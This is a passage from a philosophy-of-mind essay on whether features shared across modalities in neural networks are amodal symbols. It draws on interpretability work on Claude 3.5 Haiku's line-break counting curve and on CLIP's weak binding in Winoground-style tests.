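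The explanation works easily because the amodal theory implies little about how much a system can learn without senses. Under the theory, a text-only model could acquire complete concepts but need not, so neither the models' successes nor their failures provide much support for it. If the models have concepts at all, their successes do count against the strongest grounded view, that every thought consists entirely of percepts.

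Researchers could make the amodal explanation easier to test by controlling what information each model receives. They could train one model on pictures and text, and another on the same text plus written descriptions of everything in the pictures relevant to the test questions. If the text-only model then did as well as the other, the pictures had only added facts. If it still did worse, amodalists would need another explanation, perhaps that training on pictures teaches better ways to reason about space.

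## Whether shared features have the format of symbols

A model could store the same knowledge about spiders in different ways. Some features may be independent of the input's format. For example, the features for small size in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to be the same in English, French and Chinese. Even if such features are independent of format, that would not be enough to make them symbols on the classical view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, which also requires a symbol to have an arbitrary form and to combine with other symbols by rules.

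### Similar vectors for similar things

In a classical code, similar things need not have similar symbols. In written English, for example, "cat" looks much more like "car" than like "dog". Neural networks, by contrast, usually represent similar things with similar vectors.

| | Arbitrary code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
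| Car | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Suppose a network learns that cats need food, and does so by scoring every vector by its inner product with the cat vector. In the structured code, the dog vector scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the car vector scores 0, so the network treats dogs as needing food before it has learned anything about feeding them. In the arbitrary code, dogs and cars both score 0, and the network needs a further rule, such as that cats and dogs are animals and animals need food. The similarity between the vectors thus encodes content that a classical code can only represent separately. Swapping the dog and car vectors before the network learned about cats would make it treat cars as needing food in the structured code, but would make no difference in the arbitrary code.

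Every measure of convergence between networks relies on this kind of similarity. If two networks used arbitrary symbols, the nearest neighbours of "spider" would be accidental in each, and the networks would share neighbours only by chance. Real networks share more neighbours than that, for video as well as still pictures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also compared 143 pairs of video networks and language models, and all of them agreed more than chance would predict. Strong convergence would therefore be evidence against arbitrary symbols, even though it would support a representation that does not depend on modality.

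The argument requires only that a single network represents similar things similarly and uses that similarity. Convergence across networks also shows that the similarities are not an accident of one training run, though the convergence found so far is mostly coarse.

A defender of arbitrary symbols could reply that these measures compare whole states, which mix many features. The state for cats might contain an arbitrary symbol along with features for fur and whiskers, and only those features would make it resemble the state for dogs. This is possible, but single features can also have meaningful neighbours, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.

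### Whether symbols have to be arbitrary

An amodal theorist can also give up the claim that symbols are arbitrary. The Dewey Decimal number for dogs is 636.7, for cats 636.8 and for motor vehicles 629.2. These numbers preserve some of the similarities between the subjects without being perceptual.

Machery makes a similar point about analogue representations, in which some property of the vehicle varies with what it represents. Analogue computers use such representations, but it is implausible that they perceive anything. He adds that nobody has settled whether all perceptual representations are analogue. If he is right, structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a perceptual format.

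Haimovici (2018), in *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format*, argues, as Martínez Manrique does, that a symbol's relation to the thing it stands for need not be arbitrary. A perceptual representation could even have the same relation to that thing. She concludes that symbols and perceptual representations must differ in their code, that is, in its basic units and how they combine. This is a good reason not to define symbols by how they get their meaning. It doesn't affect the argument from similarity, though, because that argument is about how symbols relate to each other, not how each symbol relates to its object.

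If the amodal reading no longer requires symbols to have arbitrary forms, similar vectors for similar things are evidence neither against it nor for it, since the grounded and statistical readings predict them more directly. Arbitrary forms also make it easier to learn a fact about one thing without applying it to similar things. A network with a structured code that learned by the scoring method above that cats climb trees would generalize this to dogs, and would need further training to keep the two apart.

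### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an analogue format to decide when to start a new line. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. The model isn't given this information, because tokens arrive without their lengths. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

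The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the counts grow, much as people's errors grow when they estimate larger numbers. The researchers also averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A position on the curve represents a count, as the position of a speedometer's needle represents a speed.

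Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Along a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or require some very long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts similar but distinguishable in only six dimensions. It resembles the number scale imperfectly, because counts moderately far apart have vectors that point in partly opposite directions, while counts still further apart are slightly similar again.

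The model uses the curve's shape to estimate how much space is left on the line. A second curve represents the line's width, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product of the count and width vectors is then large when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate. If the 150 counts had unrelated vectors in six dimensions, no single rotation could line them all up this way.

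To test whether the model relies on the curve, the researchers took a text whose last line had 42 characters, too many for the next word, "aluminum", to fit. They changed the state x to

x − (average state for 42) + (average state for another count)

Gurnee and colleagues could make the model break the line or continue it by changing the count they inserted, even when they changed only the six dimensions. They could also make it miscount by inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in a format programmers use to compare versions of a file. The characters drew some attention heads away from the start of the line and disrupted the prediction. The researchers compare this effect to a visual illusion.

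These results support Machery's claim that a format can be analogue without coming from a sense organ. A grounded theorist might answer that counting characters is a kind of perception for a language model, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the early layers as perceiving the text. Either way, the count is not an arbitrary symbol. But it is a quantity, and quantities suit an analogue format particularly well. Other researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and years, which also have a natural order, whereas concepts such as spider and democracy have no obvious one.

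The study also complicates the use of features as evidence for symbols. The ten features describe the model's states almost as accurately as the curve does, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features, so the division is not specific to one dictionary. But a method that can only return separate features will describe a continuous curve as a set of separate features. Finding a distinct spider feature therefore does not show that the network's own code is made of distinct units.

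### Which words go with which things

Combination by rules is harder for a network than it may seem. Suppose that a network represents a description by adding up the vectors of its words. Then

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

and the network can't tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. This is the binding problem. Addition loses word order in the same way. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, cite a proof by Kang and colleagues that vectors built by adding up the parts of objects cannot solve the problem.

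Adding vectors can work if each part has its own set of directions. In the line-breaking task, Claude represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. It can add the two vectors without confusing them, and a flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't. Combining information therefore does not require discrete symbols. But these two quantities always have the same roles, while the role of a concept like "spider" can change, since a spider can frighten something or be frightened by it.

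Winoground, a test from 2022, measures whether models that match pictures with captions can handle such differences. It has 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in different arrangements. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog" as an illustration. The test has three scores:

- Text: the share of examples in which each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one;
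- Image: the share in which each caption scores higher with its own picture;
- Group: the share that pass both.

A model that scored at random would pass Group one time in six, because the two correct pairings must get the two highest of the four scores.

According to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026), all the models in the original study performed near chance. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues confirmed the weakness on over 50,000 test cases. They concluded that such models treat a caption as a bag of words, detecting which words occur but not how they are arranged. One model, BLIP, chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81 per cent confidence.

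Anudeep and Poddar tested five versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, and found Group scores from 7.25 to 12.25 per cent. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 13.25 per cent for the largest version of SigLIP 2. These scores are all below the chance level of 16.7 per cent. A model can learn something and still score below chance, as a made-up example shows.

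| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Picture B | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so the example passes Text. But caption B scores higher with picture A than with picture B, perhaps because picture A shows the dog and the cat more clearly. The example therefore fails Image and Group, even though the model's scores correctly reflect some of the difference between the captions.

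Anudeep and Poddar remove this effect by subtracting from each picture's vector the part that points towards the average of the two captions. They prove that this never changes which caption scores higher for a picture, and that it makes the Group score equal to the original Text score. Group scores rose to between 28.25 and 37.25 per cent. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because an example now passes whenever the right caption scores higher for both pictures, which would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time. The models do seem to register some of the arrangement, which the original Group score hid. But relations remain difficult, and one version of CLIP passed only 22.7 per cent of the examples that exchange a relation.

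These models do better with colours. On ColorSwap, a test whose captions swap the colours of objects, the corrected scores ranged from 32.7 per cent for one version of CLIP to 67.3 per cent for the largest SigLIP model. These scores are good evidence of some binding, but the best model still failed on about a third of the examples.

*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how well models judge the parts of a description separately and together. In one test, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was right 41 per cent of the time on separate parts but 29 per cent on the combination. A Qwen3 model also did about 12 points worse on the combination. CE-CLIP, which had further training to handle combinations, did 11 points better on the combination than on the parts, so the weakness is not inevitable in models of this type.

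*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes another model made by retraining CLIP. It gained 21.9 per cent over CLIP on the word-order part of Yuksekgonul's test, but only 5.8 per cent on matching attributes with objects. The word-order gain may overstate the improvement in binding, because a model can reject a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" just by learning that grass doesn't eat. In that test the model chooses between captions for a single picture, and Anudeep and Poddar cite earlier work in which methods that ignored the picture rivalled CLIP on most tests of this kind.

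Some of the best results come from structure that researchers add from outside the network. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* reports a Group score of 66.0 on Winoground, which it describes as the best for an open-source system. It uses a program with hand-written rules to turn each caption into triples such as (dog, chases, cat). The program supplies the symbols and the rules for combining them, so the result does not show that the network has either. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) also reports better binding of attributes to objects after adding a component that adjusts CLIP's scores to each picture.

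CLIP may lose information about the arrangement only when it compares pictures with text. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites a paper by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh whose title describes CLIP as behaving like a bag-of-words model "cross-modally but not uni-modally". Anudeep and Poddar also report that a learned linear map can recover which attribute belongs to which object from the text encoder's vectors.

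Recovering information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare such evidence to the ripples that block letters make in a pond, from which someone might work out the word. CLIP's original scoring makes little use of the information the probe recovers. The content its two encoders share is therefore closer to a list of things than to a sentence about them, which is a serious problem for treating CLIP's shared features as classical symbols.

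### Operations and operands in language models

Language models provide better evidence that shared features can be combined. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced either the features for antonyms or those for small size in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the corresponding part of the answer changed and the rest of the task stayed the same. The model seems to apply an operation to an operand, as a calculator applies "+" to different numbers.

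This result also meets a condition that Haimovici attributes to Fodor. Fodor held that any piece of a picture shows part of the scene, whereas a sentence divides meaningfully only in certain places. In "the spider frightened the cat", "the cat" is a meaningful unit, but "frightened the" is not. The operation and the operand behave like such units, because replacing either one alone has a predictable effect. The curve for character counts is more like a picture, since any stretch of it represents a range of counts.

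Part of the contrast with CLIP may come from the design of the networks. CLIP compresses a whole caption into one vector before comparing it with a picture, whereas a language model keeps a separate state for every token. The features of "spider" and "cat" can therefore stay at different positions, and attention can pass information between them. Position can then serve some of the functions that grammar has in a classical code.

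The swaps do not test binding, because the sentence contained only one operation and one operand. A harder test would use a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "hot". If researchers changed only the operation for "small", from opposite to synonym, the model should give synonyms for both words. A failure would suggest that the model represents the operations and the words but does not keep track of which belong together.

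Wu and colleagues replaced one of two colours inside Chameleon, and a similar test could extend their experiment. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, they could replace the red inside the model with the word "green" and ask for the colour of each object. If its answers were green for the cube and blue for the sphere, the model would have combined content from a word with content from a picture and matched each colour to its object.

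The table sets what each reading expects of shared features beside what researchers have found.

| Property | Amodal symbols | Grounded representations | Shared statistics | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from input | Complete | Partial, with traces of the senses | As far as the inputs share information | Strong across languages, partial across pictures, sounds and text |
| Structural resemblance | Absent in the classical version, possible in others | Follows similarities in perception | Follows patterns of co-occurrence | Common within networks, mostly coarse between modalities |
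| Combination | By rules that depend on form | By combining simulations | As far as the training data reward it | Separate operation and operand in a language model, weak binding in CLIP-type models |
| Re-enactment | Unnecessary, at most a by-product or an aid | Necessary for at least some thought | No prediction | One suggestive case with a picture of a sum, no clear test |
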